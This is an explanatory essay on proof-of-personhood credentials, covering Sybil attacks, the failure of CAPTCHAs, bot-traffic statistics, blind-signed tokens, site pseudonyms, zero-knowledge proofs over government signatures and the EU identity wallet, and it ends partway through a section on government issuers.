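# Who should issue proof-of-personhood credentials

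## What a personhood credential is and what bot traffic has to do with it

A personhood credential is a digital credential showing only that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. A holder can present it to a website without giving a name, a date of birth or a document number. Governments, platforms, device makers, biometric companies and networks of people who vouch for one another offer such credentials or something close to them. These issuers differ in whom they can reach, what they learn about the people they enrol and how easily their position could be misused, so it matters which of them websites come to rely on.

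A site here means any online service that asks for a credential. When a request arrives from a network address, the site has to work out whether a person is behind it and whether it has already counted that person. A forum that allows one account per member needs to know both, as does a shop that gives each new customer one free month, but neither needs to know who the person is.

### Human, unique, named, present

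Public discussion tends to conflate four claims about a user. A user is human if a person, rather than a program, is behind the account. A user is unique if they have no other account on the same site. A user is named if the site can tie them to a legal identity, as a bank must. A user is present if they are at the screen now, rather than asleep while software uses their login.

Proof that an account holder is human doesn't establish who they are or that they have only one account. Someone who runs forty accounts could truthfully prove that a human runs each one. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, the Georgetown policy researcher Renée DiResta recounts how an employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee needed to know who was behind the call, and proof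 that it was some human would not have prevented the loss, because the criminals were human too.

A personhood credential supports its holder's claims to be human and unique. It deliberately omits the holder's name, and it cannot show that the holder is present. Porcelli (2026) acknowledges this last limit in *Clear Human Web*, which proposes that a browser redeem an anonymous token at each site. The token proves that a person vouches for the browser, but not that this person is the one reading. It also doesn't show whether a person wrote a page, since a person can vouch for a page that a machine wrote.

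### The two requirements

The definition comes from *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), whose authors worked at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and about twenty other organisations. The paper describes three parties. The issuer checks a person at enrolment and grants the credential. The holder keeps it, usually on a phone. The site requires proof of the credential, and its operator decides which issuers to accept. After enrolling once, a holder can use the credential at many sites without going back to the issuer.

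Adler and colleagues set two requirements for such a system.

1. **Credential limits.** The issuer gives at most one credential to each eligible person. It therefore needs an effective uniqueness check at enrolment, a way of telling whether the applicant has enrolled before. Credentials must also expire, or holders must re-authenticate from time to time, so that a stolen or borrowed one does not work for ever.
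2. **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** A holder appears at each site under a pseudonym that exists only for that site. The issuer cannot trace where the holder goes, and sites cannot match their users with one another's, even if sites and issuer pool everything they have.

The credential limit stops a user whom a forum has banned from enrolling again under a new pseudonym, and unlinkability stops the credential from being used to track its holder across the web. Together they let a forum enforce a ban against someone it cannot identify. The cryptography, mainly zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else), builds on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s.

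The requirements also conflict. To refuse someone a second credential, an issuer has to keep some information about everyone it has enrolled, but to protect their privacy it must keep as little as possible. Much of the difference between kinds of issuer is in what they keep, how long they keep it, and who could get hold of it.

The limit applies per issuer. A person who enrols with three issuers holds three credentials, and a site that accepts all three may count that person three times. "Proof of personhood", an older term from blockchain communities, often meant a stricter limit of one identity per person across the whole system. Adler and colleagues chose the looser rule because it leaves room for several issuers.

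Unlike a personhood credential, an ordinary digital ID is used to answer the question DiResta phrases as "which legally recognized person are you?" Adler and colleagues give the example of Estonia's national card, which citizens use to sign contracts online and which was not designed to conceal which cardholder is signing. A contract needs to identify its signer, but that is far more information than an anonymous forum needs, and revealing it may be dangerous for a dissident.

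The difference lies in what the site and the issuer learn when someone uses the credential, not in who issues it. A state could give a personhood credential to everyone with a tax number and have no way to trace its use, and many private companies check a passport or driving licence at enrolment but issue a credential that shows neither. DiResta uses the term more broadly, to include proof of attributes such as being over 18. Adler and colleagues treat proof of age as a separate anonymous credential that a holder may combine with a personhood credential. Keeping them separate is tidier, since checking someone's age doesn't require counting people.

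### Why there has to be an issuer

Without issuers, sites that try to work out for themselves who is real are vulnerable to the Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many independent participants to gain influence or evade limits. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that such attacks remain possible under any realistic conditions unless a logically central authority certifies identities. In Porcelli's account of the result, the alternative is a trusted agency.

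A system in which nobody certifies identities can judge them only by what they do. It can set each one a task that uses up some resource, such as computing power or storage, and accept those that finish. The task has to be light enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can finish ρ tasks (rounded down) and pass as ρ participants. That limit holds only if the system tests all identities at the same moment. If it tests them as they arrive, the attacker can use the same machine for one false identity after another, without limit. Asking accepted participants to vouch for newcomers does not solve this problem by itself, because false identities that got in early can vouch for others.

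A system could escape this result only if its participants had roughly equal resources and were all tested at the same time, and the open web meets neither condition. A "logically central" authority can still consist of many offices in many towns, provided that they act as a single body when they decide whether an applicant already has an identity.

Later designs tried to rely on the pattern of social ties between users instead of an issuer. One of them, SybilGuard, accepted that an authority issuing one credential per human being would easily control Sybil attacks, as Porcelli reports. Its objections were practical ones, that it is hard to establish a single body every user in the world trusts and that demands for sensitive information scare people away. These are good objections to particular issuers, but a site that accepts no issuer has to go back to testing resources.

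### What happened to CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA, the puzzle in which a visitor reads warped letters or picks out traffic lights, is a resource test. It requires a few seconds of human perception, which programs used to lack. DiResta describes how CAPTCHAs moved from distorted text to an "I'm not a robot" box that scored mouse movements in the background, and then to invisible systems that graded visitors without their knowledge.

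People were paid to solve CAPTCHAs long before machines could solve them. By 2010, according to Porcelli, a market resold human solvers' labour for as little as one dollar per thousand puzzles. At that price, a CAPTCHA added a tenth of a cent to the cost of a fake account.

Programs have since removed even that cost. In one study from Porcelli's 2026 review, a solver passes every challenge of reCAPTCHAv2, a widely used Google product, in no more attempts than a person needs. Another solver is more accurate than humans on most benchmarks for visual-reasoning puzzles. A comparison of seven commercial solving services and six AI agents found puzzle-based defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail some tests that look for a realistic interface and a plausible history of actions, but each new defence holds for only a few months before solvers adapt to it. People now find the puzzles harder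 than they used to.

Sites still use CAPTCHAs. In September 2026, TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) detected reCAPTCHA on about 3.6 million of the 29.9 million live business domains it crawls, roughly one in eight. reCAPTCHA will still stop a crude script on a contact form, but not anyone who has a reason to get through.

Adler and colleagues also describe weaknesses in the other common checks. Virtual numbers have made phone verification cheap to pass. AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and a site that asks for one collects far more about honest users than it needs. Charging a fee deters poor users more than profitable criminals. Labels and watermarks that identify AI-written text miss false accounts that only repost what real people wrote.

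Even a perfect CAPTCHA could only establish that a human solved the puzzle. The same human could solve another one a minute later and open a second account. Adler and colleagues therefore moved the test offline. Their design relies on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography, both of which were beyond it when they wrote in 2024. The issuer checks the person once, by some means with an offline component such as a visit or a physical document, and the person then uses cryptography to prove that the check took place.

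### What the traffic figures count

Arguments for personhood credentials often open with the news that bots now outnumber people online. Whether they do depends on the denominator.

The best-known figure comes from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. Its data showed bots making 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that bots would overtake people at the end of 2027. The security company Thales puts bots at 53% of traffic in 2025 in its *Bad Bot Report* (2026). But when TechnologyChecker queried Cloudflare's public data for requests of every kind, bots made only 35.5% of them in the third quarter of 2026.

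| What the figure counts | Earlier bot share | Latest bot share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network | about 56.5% (2025) | 57.5% (June 2026) |
| All requests on Cloudflare's network | 30.1% (third quarter of 2025) | 35.5% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Traffic to the applications that Thales defends | 49.6% (2023) | 53% (2025) |

The two Cloudflare figures describe the same network, but one counts only requests for pages and the other counts all requests. When a person opens a page, the browser requests the page and then dozens of images, scripts and fonts, while many crawlers take only the text. Bots therefore make up a larger share of page requests than of all requests. Thales monitors login pages, checkouts and other targets that its customers pay it to protect, and bots concentrate there.

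The date of the crossover is also uncertain. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, a report on Cloudflare's review of 2025, puts people at 43.5% of page requests that year, so they were in the minority on this measure well before June 2026. Prince called the data "a bit messy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online, Cloudflare boss laments*. Osmonbekov says Thales dated the change to 2023, but Thales' *Bots now make up nearly half of all internet traffic globally* (2024) gives the bot share for that year as 49.6%. The newest monthly value for all requests, 36.15% in September 2026, is provisional. Much of its rise came on a single day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which TechnologyChecker attributes to a change in how Cloudflare classifies requests.

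flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of presenting the page figure as a fact about the whole internet. The complaint about the wording is fair, but the accusation of lying goes too far, since the number is accurate for what it counts. Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than half of traffic on the internet is non-human, but they give no denominator.

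A larger problem with using these figures to decide about credentials is that they all count requests rather than people or accounts. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were made to collect AI training data. Such a crawler can read every article a newspaper has published without opening an account or casting a vote. IBM researcher Sandi Besen, quoted in the company's *The web's top user?*, points out that one person's question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. In June 2026 bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore and 11.8% of those from Mexico, a gap that TechnologyChecker says mostly reflects where the data centres are.

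Bot traffic totals can also hide fraud, since the number of fake accounts could double even while bot traffic halved. Thales blocked 17.2 trillion bot requests in 2025. Forging ten thousand signatures on a petition might take only a few tens of thousands of requests, too few to notice in that total, but enough to decide whether a parliament debates the petition.

So a bot majority justifies managing crawlers, but does not by itself justify asking people for credentials. Sites can manage crawlers more directly by blocking them, charging them, or asking them to sign their requests. In the third quarter of 2026, 37% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network received an error code of the type that includes refusals, up from 14% a year earlier.

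Porcelli would dispute part of this. In the *Clear Human Web* proposal, sites admit only people and the declared crawlers they choose, so the credential controls who can read a page, and the crawlers themselves are the harm. The argument has some force against machines that disguise themselves, because blocking rules miss them. But the overall bot share is poor evidence for it, since that share includes Google's search crawler and others that most sites welcome. The proposal would also seriously disadvantage people without a credential, who would be unable to read a page when they might otherwise only have lost a vote in an online poll.

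### Where people have to be counted

The case for credentials is stronger for systems that count people. DiResta uses "Sybil collapse" to describe what happens to these systems when one person can run a thousand convincing agents. Her examples are public comments on proposed regulations, product reviews, ratings, petitions and the general sense of what most people online think. The list should also include votes in decentralised autonomous organisations, the member-run bodies that govern some cryptocurrencies, when members split their holdings across many wallets to gain influence. It should also include offers limited to one per person, such as free trials and "airdrops", in which crypto projects hand out free tokens.

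In all of these cases, an extra identity is useful even if everything posted under it is true and well written. When the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dropped a new logo after an online backlash in 2025, one analysis that DiResta cites found that 44.5% of the posts in the first 24 hours were automated. Plenty of real customers disliked the logo, but the company could not tell how many.

A weather site or an encyclopedia doesn't have this problem, because nothing changes if one reader appears as fifty. A bank has a different problem, which is that it needs to know its customers' names.

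Figures on accounts are more relevant here than figures on traffic, though they are scarcer and usually come from the platforms themselves. Porcelli reports Meta's estimate that roughly 10% of the accounts active on its services each month are duplicates and roughly 4% are false. By this estimate, people with more than one account are a bigger distortion than accounts with no genuine user behind them. A test that only distinguishes humans from machines would not catch the duplicates.

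## How a site can check a credential without learning who holds it

Suppose Alice has enrolled with an issuer and keeps her credential on her phone. In one week she joins a forum, signs a petition and claims a free month from a streaming service. Each site's operator wants to count her only once, and she would rather the three operators could not match their records about her.

Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) recounts that in the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum expected people would have to present electronic credentials in daily life, and proposed the anonymous credential to protect their privacy. Two later versions of the idea suit Alice's case. In one, the issuer gives her a supply of single-use tokens that it has signed without seeing them. In the other, her phone proves that it holds a valid credential and gives each site a pseudonym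 used only there.

### What an ordinary credential gives away

An ordinary digital credential is a list of facts about Alice, digitally signed by the issuer. The signature is a number that only the issuer can produce and that anyone can check with the issuer's public key. If Alice sends the whole credential to the forum, the forum learns her name, date of birth and everything else on the list. The petition site and the streaming service get the same list, so the three can easily match their records. The issuer takes no part in the check and doesn't learn where she used the credential, unless a site asks it whether the credential is still valid.

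Selective disclosure lets Alice show some of the facts and withhold the rest. The issuer signs a "salted hash" of each fact, a short code computed from the fact and a random number. To reveal one fact, Alice sends it with its random number, and the site recomputes the code and checks that it matches the signed one. The mobile document format, or mdoc, works this way. California, Arizona and several other US states use it for driving licences on phones, and the EU requires it for its digital identity wallets.

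Even if Alice reveals no facts about herself, she has to send the issuer's signature and her phone's public key, which are the same at all three sites. Sites that pool their records can therefore follow her from one to the next, and a site that shows the issuer what it received can find out who she is (Frigo and shelat, 2024, *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*).

To stop sites from matching her, the issuer can give Alice a batch of copies, each with its own key and signature, and her phone can use each copy once. The EU's first wallets do this, which Frigo and shelat say can mean thousands of documents per user. The issuer has still seen every copy, so a site and the issuer together can identify her as before. In slides from May 2026, the cryptographer Anja Lehmann concludes that this does not meet the unlinkability requirement in eIDAS, the EU's regulation on digital identity. Batches are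 also a problem for proof of personhood because each copy looks like a different holder, so a site cannot tell twenty people from one person with twenty copies.

### Tokens that the issuer signs without seeing

Chaum's blind signature prevents the issuer from recognising what it has signed. The version in use today relies on RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s. The issuer publishes a large number n and an exponent e, and keeps a matching exponent d secret. If you raise a number to the power e, raise the result to the power d, and keep only the remainder after dividing by n, you get the original number back. In outline, Alice gets a token as follows.

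1. Her phone picks a long random serial number and hashes it to a number m.
2. The phone picks a second random number r and sends the issuer m·r^e.
3. The issuer checks that Alice is entitled to a token, raises what it received to the power d, and returns the result, which equals m^d·r.
4. The phone divides by r. This leaves m^d, the issuer's ordinary signature on m.

The issuer has seen only m·r^e, which could hide any serial number because r is random. When Alice joins the forum, her phone sends the serial number and the signature. The forum checks the signature with the issuer's public key, confirms that the serial number is not on its list of spent tokens, and adds it to the list.

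Privacy Pass is the standard version of this scheme. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026), it is the most widely deployed anonymous credential in the world. Cloudflare uses it to spare visitors CAPTCHAs, Apple and Google have their own versions, and billions of people probably use it every day without knowing. But Porcelli points out that its current issuers vouch only for a solved puzzle or a genuine device, not for a person. The technology for carrying personhood tokens therefore already works at scale, but it lacks an issuer that checks people.

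The standard also has a faster variant based on elliptic curves, but a site needs the issuer's secret key to check that variant's tokens. This works for a company that checks its own tokens, but would not suit a credential that thousands of unrelated sites accept, because any of them could use the key to make tokens.

Alice's phone can collect tokens in advance or fetch one when a site demands it. Fetching on demand lets the site tie the token to that visit, so nobody can hoard tokens or use them elsewhere. But the issuer then has to be online whenever anyone visits any site, and the time of the request may identify Alice. Collecting tokens in advance avoids both problems but has a small weakness. In Porcelli's design, a dishonest forum could take the token Alice has just used there and open a session at the petition site with it. This reveals nothing about Alice but uses up one of her visits.

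With tokens collected in advance, the forum learns only that a visitor holds a valid token from a certain issuer. The three sites hold three unrelated random numbers. The issuer knows that Alice collected, say, thirty tokens on Monday, but it cannot tell which tokens were hers, even if it combines its records with those of all three sites. A dishonest issuer could identify her tokens by signing them with a key it uses for nobody else. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) therefore advises having phones check that everyone is getting the same key.

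Tokens this private are good for limiting how fast anyone can use a site but poor for enforcing one vote per person. Since the issuer cannot see where tokens go, it can limit only how many each person gets in a given period. Porcelli shows that the number of times one person can appear as a new visitor on a site is at most the sum of the allowances from all the issuers the site accepts. If the petition site accepts two issuers and each gives out thirty tokens a month, Alice can sign sixty times that month. An allowance of one token would protect the petition, but Alice would then have to choose between visiting one site a month and showing all three sites the same serial number, which they could use to match her.

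Tokens also leave a site unable to ban anyone. The forum can end a spammer's session, but the spammer's next token looks like a new visitor's. The forum also can't ask the issuer to stop supplying the spammer with tokens, because it doesn't know who the spammer is. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) adds that once tokens are in circulation, it is difficult to cancel some without cancelling all of them or endangering users' privacy.

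### A different pseudonym for each site

The design with pseudonyms starts with a secret. At enrolment, Alice's phone generates a long random number, and the issuer signs a credential containing it without seeing it. When she joins the forum, her phone computes a site pseudonym, in outline

N = H(secret, site, period)

where H is a hash function. The same inputs always give the same N, but nobody can work back from N to the secret. The phone sends N to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof of the following statement: "I hold a credential that this issuer signed, it is valid today, and N is the hash of the secret inside it, this site's name and the current period."

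To make the proof, the phone runs the whole check, including verifying the issuer's signature, and commits to a masked record of the steps. It then opens the record at random points. A false record would almost certainly fail at one of these points, and the masking ensures that the opened parts reveal nothing about the credential. In the original form of these proofs, the site chooses the points in a long exchange with the phone. Current systems derive them from a hash of the record, so the phone only has to send one message.

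The forum verifies the proof and looks up N. If N is new, Alice can open an account. If N already belongs to an account, she is a returning member, and if N is on the ban list, the forum turns her away. The petition site and the streaming service each see a different value of N, and they cannot link these values to each other or to the forum's.

This only works if the issuer doesn't know Alice's secret. An issuer that knew every holder's secret could compute H for each of them on any site it chose. With ten million holders and three sites, that is thirty million hashes, which a laptop could do in minutes. Porcelli proposes, as a long-term goal, a pseudonym derived from the identity data in a state's wallet, the site and the period. It would also need an input that the state doesn't hold, or the state could identify every holder on every site.

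The length of the period determines how long a ban lasts and how long a site can link a person's activity. If the period is a month, the forum's ban on a spammer lapses at the end of the month, and the forum cannot connect Alice's January posts with her February ones. Without a period, the ban and the forum's ability to link Alice's posts both last as long as the secret. After five years of posts about her job, her illness and her town, the forum may well work out who she is.

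The table compares what each party can learn from the credential alone, assuming that no one contacts the issuer during a visit and nothing else identifies the holder.

| What Alice presents | One site learns | The three sites together | A site and the issuer together | Can a site ban her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole credential | Her name and all other facts in it | Can match her | Can identify her | Yes |
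| Selective disclosure | The facts she reveals, and a fixed signature and key | Can match her | Can identify her | Yes |
| Selective disclosure with one-time copies | The facts she reveals | Cannot match her, unless those facts do | Can identify her | No |
| Blind-signed tokens | That a valid token came from this issuer | Cannot match her | Cannot identify her | No |
| Site pseudonym | That she is a valid holder, and what she has done there in this period | Cannot match her | Cannot identify her | Yes, for the period |

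Site pseudonyms are clearly the better design for counting people. A site running a petition, a vote or a free trial needs to recognise someone who has already taken part, and only the pseudonym allows this without giving the site something it can match with other sites' records.

Some newer proposals try to allow bans without pseudonyms. In PACT, which Mozilla began to sketch with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others in May 2026, the browser holds a credential with a hidden counter. At each visit the browser proves that the counter is above a threshold, and the site raises or lowers it without seeing its value. To ban an abuser, the site doesn't return an updated credential, so it never has to recognise the abuser on later visits. The abuser can return with a new credential, but getting one requires another endorsement from a subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing.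 Many people have several of these, so PACT in this form limits abuse but doesn't limit each person to one credential. IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes a simpler credential that its holder can present a fixed number of times, with no way to link one use to another.

The issuer's name can also reveal something about the holder. If a site asks each visitor for proofs from ten issuers, the yes and no answers can sort visitors into as many as 1,024 groups. Mozilla proposes "issuer blinding", in which the holder proves that the credential comes from one of the issuers the site accepts without showing which. The site then can't see which issuer is letting bots through, so Mozilla also proposes computing a quality score for each issuer from encrypted reports. The site can also trust a newcomer only as much as it would trust a holder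 from its weakest issuer, so a site that uses issuer blinding has good reason to accept only a few issuers.

### Proofs about signatures that governments already use

A state could use either design for a new credential, but hundreds of millions of people already have passports, licences and identity cards that would serve as a starting point. Cryptographers have designed signatures, such as BBS+, that make zero-knowledge proofs easy, but governments mostly sign with an older standard, ECDSA. *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, by ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, explains that ECDSA was not designed for such proofs, but standards agencies in the US, the UK and Germany have not approved the algorithms that were.

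Hardware limits both issuers and phones. Many issuers keep their signing keys in modules that support only ECDSA or RSA, and Frigo and shelat gathered from informal interviews that these issuers would not or could not pay to replace them. Phones have a similar limit in the secure element, a chip that holds a key and prevents anyone from copying it. Anonymous credentials particularly need this protection because if a thousand bots used copies of one credential and gave no pseudonym, their proofs would not show that they shared it. IETF's *ECDSA-PoP* (2026), a July draft, names the lack of an efficient way to tie anonymous credentials to existing chips as a key reason the first EU wallets did not use such credentials.

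The solution is to leave the government's signature as it is and prove in zero knowledge that it is valid. Earlier attempts were far too slow. With one common toolkit, a proof about a single ECDSA signature took 140 seconds and needed 973 megabytes of shared parameters, according to slides from Google (2025). Most proof systems depend on a shortcut for multiplying polynomials that works only in number systems with a certain structure. The number system behind the usual ECDSA curve lacks that structure, so earlier designs simulated its arithmetic in a different number system, which took 40 to 100 times as many operations.

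Longfellow, the system Frigo and shelat built at Google, extends the curve's own number system until the shortcut works, which takes about four times the normal computation. It handles the credential's hashes in a separate binary number system, where processing them is almost ten times faster, and checks that both halves of the proof concern the same credential. It also condenses the whole computation into a short transcript, so the step that needs the most computing applies only to that transcript.

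Crescent, from Microsoft and Berkeley researchers, does most of its computation in advance. The phone computes one large proof when the credential arrives, then re-randomises it for each site so that no two presentations look alike. eID Privacy's *Crescent Longfellow showdown* (2025) compares Crescent with Longfellow.

| | Longfellow | Crescent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, once per credential | None | 20 seconds for a web-format credential, 140 seconds for a mobile driving licence (on a workstation) |
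| Time to make a proof | 1.17 seconds (on a Pixel 6 Pro phone) | About 1 second |
| Time to check a proof | 0.68 seconds (on the same phone) | Under 1 second |
| Size of the proof | About 300 kilobytes | 1 to 15 kilobytes |
| Shared parameters | None | 500 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes |
| Outside audit by November 2025 | Yes | No |

Crescent's large shared parameters are a bigger problem than the waiting time. Someone has to generate them, and anyone who kept the random numbers behind them could forge proofs. Frigo and shelat think a joint ceremony to generate them is impractical when every one of many issuers must take part, and designed Longfellow to work without one. Longfellow's longer proofs are a minor drawback by comparison. A check takes 0.52 seconds on the desktop processor they tested, so a forum with a million logins a day would need about six such processors running continuously.

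Longfellow's proofs would also remain secure against a quantum computer, while Crescent's would not. But a quantum computer could still forge the ECDSA signatures that both systems make proofs about, which limits this advantage.

Neither system, as published, lets a site count people. According to Porcelli, the European Commission's two specifications for zero-knowledge proofs in wallets do not cover pseudonyms. The published Longfellow proof always discloses at least one fact, and nobody has described a version that discloses none. Without a pseudonym, the petition site could not tell that two visits came from the same person, so Alice could sign as often as she liked. Adding a pseudonym means extending the steps that the proof covers, and eID Privacy finds that Longfellow's public tools offer no easy way to do this. EU wallets must already produce a pseudonym for a site on request, but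 users can delete it and get another, so a site cannot use it to enforce a ban.

Nicolas Mohnblatt reports that Google Wallet uses the Longfellow scheme to check ages. ISRG has written its own implementation, which a partner plans to build into an EU wallet. By late October 2026, the core library of the EU's reference wallet offered Longfellow proofs as an option, but the reference app did not enable them. In 2025, researchers cited in Biometric Update's *Complexity, lack of standards holding back confidence in Zero-Knowledge Proofs* predicted that zero-knowledge proofs would not be ready for the wallets' launch at the end of 2026, and they appear to have been right. In *Europe’s Age Verification Push Raises Privacy Issues Beyond Data Confidentiality*, van Gend (2026) notes that eIDAS does not require the use of such proofs. In *Anonymous age verification*, the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen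 (2026) considers the classical cryptography mostly solved, but finds it unclear how to deploy it in a form that people can use safely and that works across the whole EU.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that opposes all mandatory online age checks, argued in 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs do not make these checks acceptable. Its main objections would also apply to personhood credentials.

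EFF warns that the issuer could track every use of a credential, because the token creates "a constant link back to the entity that verified you". This is true of one-time copies, since the issuer has seen each copy and can recognise it in a site's records. It is also true of any system that contacts the issuer by name at each visit. But the issuer cannot recognise a blind-signed token, and Alice's phone can make a Longfellow proof without contacting the issuer. EFF's warning is better supported in the case of the EU's age-verification app. EFF reports that the app's zero-knowledge features, which are meant to prevent such tracking, work only in a demonstration build, and Porcelli notes that the provider has seen every age attestation it issued. The app's users therefore depend on the provider not comparing records with sites.

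A harder objection to answer is EFF's fear that an authoritarian government could make an issuer withdraw someone's credential and so cut them off from the internet. Every design with an issuer has this weakness, even if the issuer can't see which sites Alice uses. But an issuer that can't see them also can't shut her out of only one newspaper's comment pages, so it has to cancel the whole credential. With tokens, she can also keep using those she already has until the issuer's key expires. A short-lived key is safer against theft but gives her less time.

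EFF also describes a central age check as a single point of failure. If the issuer goes offline, tokens fetched on demand stop working everywhere, but stored tokens and zero-knowledge proofs keep working for a time. A stolen signing key is worse than an outage under every design, because the thief can create any number of fake people. Forged blind-signed tokens look the same as real ones, so the only remedy is to retire the key, which cancels everyone's tokens.

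Using several issuers would spread these risks, but Davidson and colleagues concede that it would also weaken privacy, because a user is easier to pick out among a small issuer's users than among a large one's. This is a reason to concentrate the system in a few large issuers. EFF's criticism on this point applies to the cryptographic designs as much as to the cruder ones, at least until issuer blinding is in use.

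### How a researcher got past the EU's age app

The European Commission published its age-verification app in April 2026 as a template for member states. The security researcher Paul Moore bypassed it that month and again in July. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026) describes two methods. In one, Moore's software imitated the app but skipped the identity-document check. In the other, it passed a site's request to a different phone with a genuine credential and returned that phone's answer. EFF describes the flaw somewhat differently, as the repeated use of one "over-18" token.

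The imitation app worked because the system trusted software on the user's own device to carry out the enrolment check. An issuer that checks people itself avoids this problem. The relay is a more fundamental problem, and better mathematics would not fix it, because every signature is real and the proof is correct. The proof shows only that some adult's phone answered, but the site treats it as evidence that the person at the screen is an adult.

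Moore concludes that age checks can't be trusted unless they are tied to identity, and expects governments to demand names next. Another expert, quoted in TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*, still thinks a correctly built system could let people prove their age without revealing their identity. The Commission replied that it also relies on parents, and that the app is meant to keep children from coming across such content by accident.

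Names would not stop a relay either, because a phone can forward a named credential as easily as an anonymous one. They would let a site notice that the same adult had apparently logged in a thousand times, but a site pseudonym would show this without revealing the name. Age proofs are not counted, so one willing adult can supply them to any number of children. A phone with a personhood credential could supply only one account per site, though a relay would still let the holder lend out that account. Van Gend reports that some companies want holders to pass a face or fingerprint check every time they present a proof. This would make lending harder, but would add a biometric check to something as minor as signing a petition.

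### What the cryptography cannot hide

When Alice's phone sends a proof, the site also receives her network address. If she visits all three sites from home on the same evening, they can use that address to link her visits despite the pseudonyms. The anonymity network Tor would hide her address, but few people use Tor to sign a petition. Her browser also reveals its version, screen size, fonts and settings, which together may be distinctive enough to recognise. An advertising company with code on all three sites could use these details to link her accounts without handling her credential. A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't stop a site from asking for her email address on the next page.

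Timing can identify a user mainly when she fetches tokens on demand. If the issuer signs a token for Alice at 14:03:07 and the forum admits someone a second later, the issuer and the forum can together guess that it was Alice. The guess is less reliable if many other people fetched tokens in the same second. Cloudflare handles hundreds of thousands of transactions per second, which probably makes matching difficult, although a quick test in Cryptography Engineering gave mixed results. Matching would be much easier with a new issuer that had only a few thousand users. If Alice stores her tokens for a week before using them, she is hidden among everyone who collected tokens under the same key.

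The issuer still has its enrolment record. If it signs tokens, it also knows how many Alice collects and when. Where each country has its own issuer, every site can tell from the issuer's name which country she comes from. Someone who steals the enrolment record, or obtains it by court order, may learn that Alice holds a credential, but not that she joined the forum, signed the petition or took the free month.

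## Governments as issuers

An issuer has to check whether a person already has a credential before giving them one. Most governments are well placed to do this because they already keep track of residents to tax them, pay their pensions and give each of them one vote. A government could use these records to issue personhood credentials itself, or let private issuers rely on its documents. But a government can also pass laws, demand records and decide who is a citizen, which gives it more ways than a company has to misuse its position as an issuer.

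### How a state avoids counting someone twice

In a country with a population register, a child gets an entry at birth, usually with an identity number. The entry stays with the person through changes of name and address until an official records the death. When an adult applies for an identity card, an official compares the applicant's face with earlier photographs and looks up the entry. The official refuses a second card if the entry already has a valid one, and will find no entry for an invented name.

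This check is only as reliable as the register. Estonia and the Nordic countries each have a single register covering everyone who lives there. The United States and the United Kingdom have no such register, so their officials establish identity from birth certificates, social security numbers and older documents that different offices hold. American states issue driving licences separately, but many use a shared lookup service to check whether an applicant already has a licence from another state.

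India chose biometrics to detect duplicate applications for Aadhaar, its national identity number, because many adults lacked birth records. The issuing agency takes ten fingerprints, scans of both irises and a photograph from each applicant. It compares them with the records of everyone already enrolled, more than a billion people, and refuses a new number if it finds a match. This method works without a civil register, but it requires a central biometric database and fails some people whose fingerprints or irises are hard to read.

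### From a register entry to a credential

The state can issue the credential itself. Alice identifies herself at a town hall or with the chip in her identity card. The office records in the register that she has enrolled and signs a credential containing a secret stored only on her phone. The office knows that Alice has a credential but not where she uses it. If she loses her phone, the office cancels the old credential before it issues another.

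A private issuer can also work from state documents. Passports and many identity cards have a chip holding data that the state has signed, so the issuer can check the signature without contacting the government. It must also recognise Alice if she tries to enrol again. Her passport number changes when she renews the passport, but her name, date of birth and place of birth last longer. The issuer can hash these together with a secret key and store only the result. The key prevents others from hashing every entry in a list of citizens to see who has enrolled, but the issuer can still do this, as can anyone who obtains the key.

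Some states have had parts of such a system for years. The chip in a German identity card can compute a different pseudonym for each online service without revealing the holder's name, but the pseudonyms are tied to the card and change when it is replaced. India's identity agency gives each company a different token for the same Aadhaar number. This stops companies from matching their customers with each other's, but the agency computes the tokens and can match them all.

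### The EU wallet and its deadline

The EU's digital identity wallet is the largest current attempt to put state identity on phones. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents at least one free wallet by 24 December 2026, though residents don't have to use it. The wallet holds "person identification data", a signed record of the holder's names, date and place of birth, and nationality. heise online's *EU Commission undermines data protection of digital wallet* describes a German prototype in which the phone reads this data from the chip in the holder's identity card and stores a signed copy.

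EU rules require the data set to be unique within the member state, and Porcelli treats it as a credential that exists once per person. Read strictly, the requirement only stops two people from having the same data set. Whether one person can have two depends on the national register behind the wallet.

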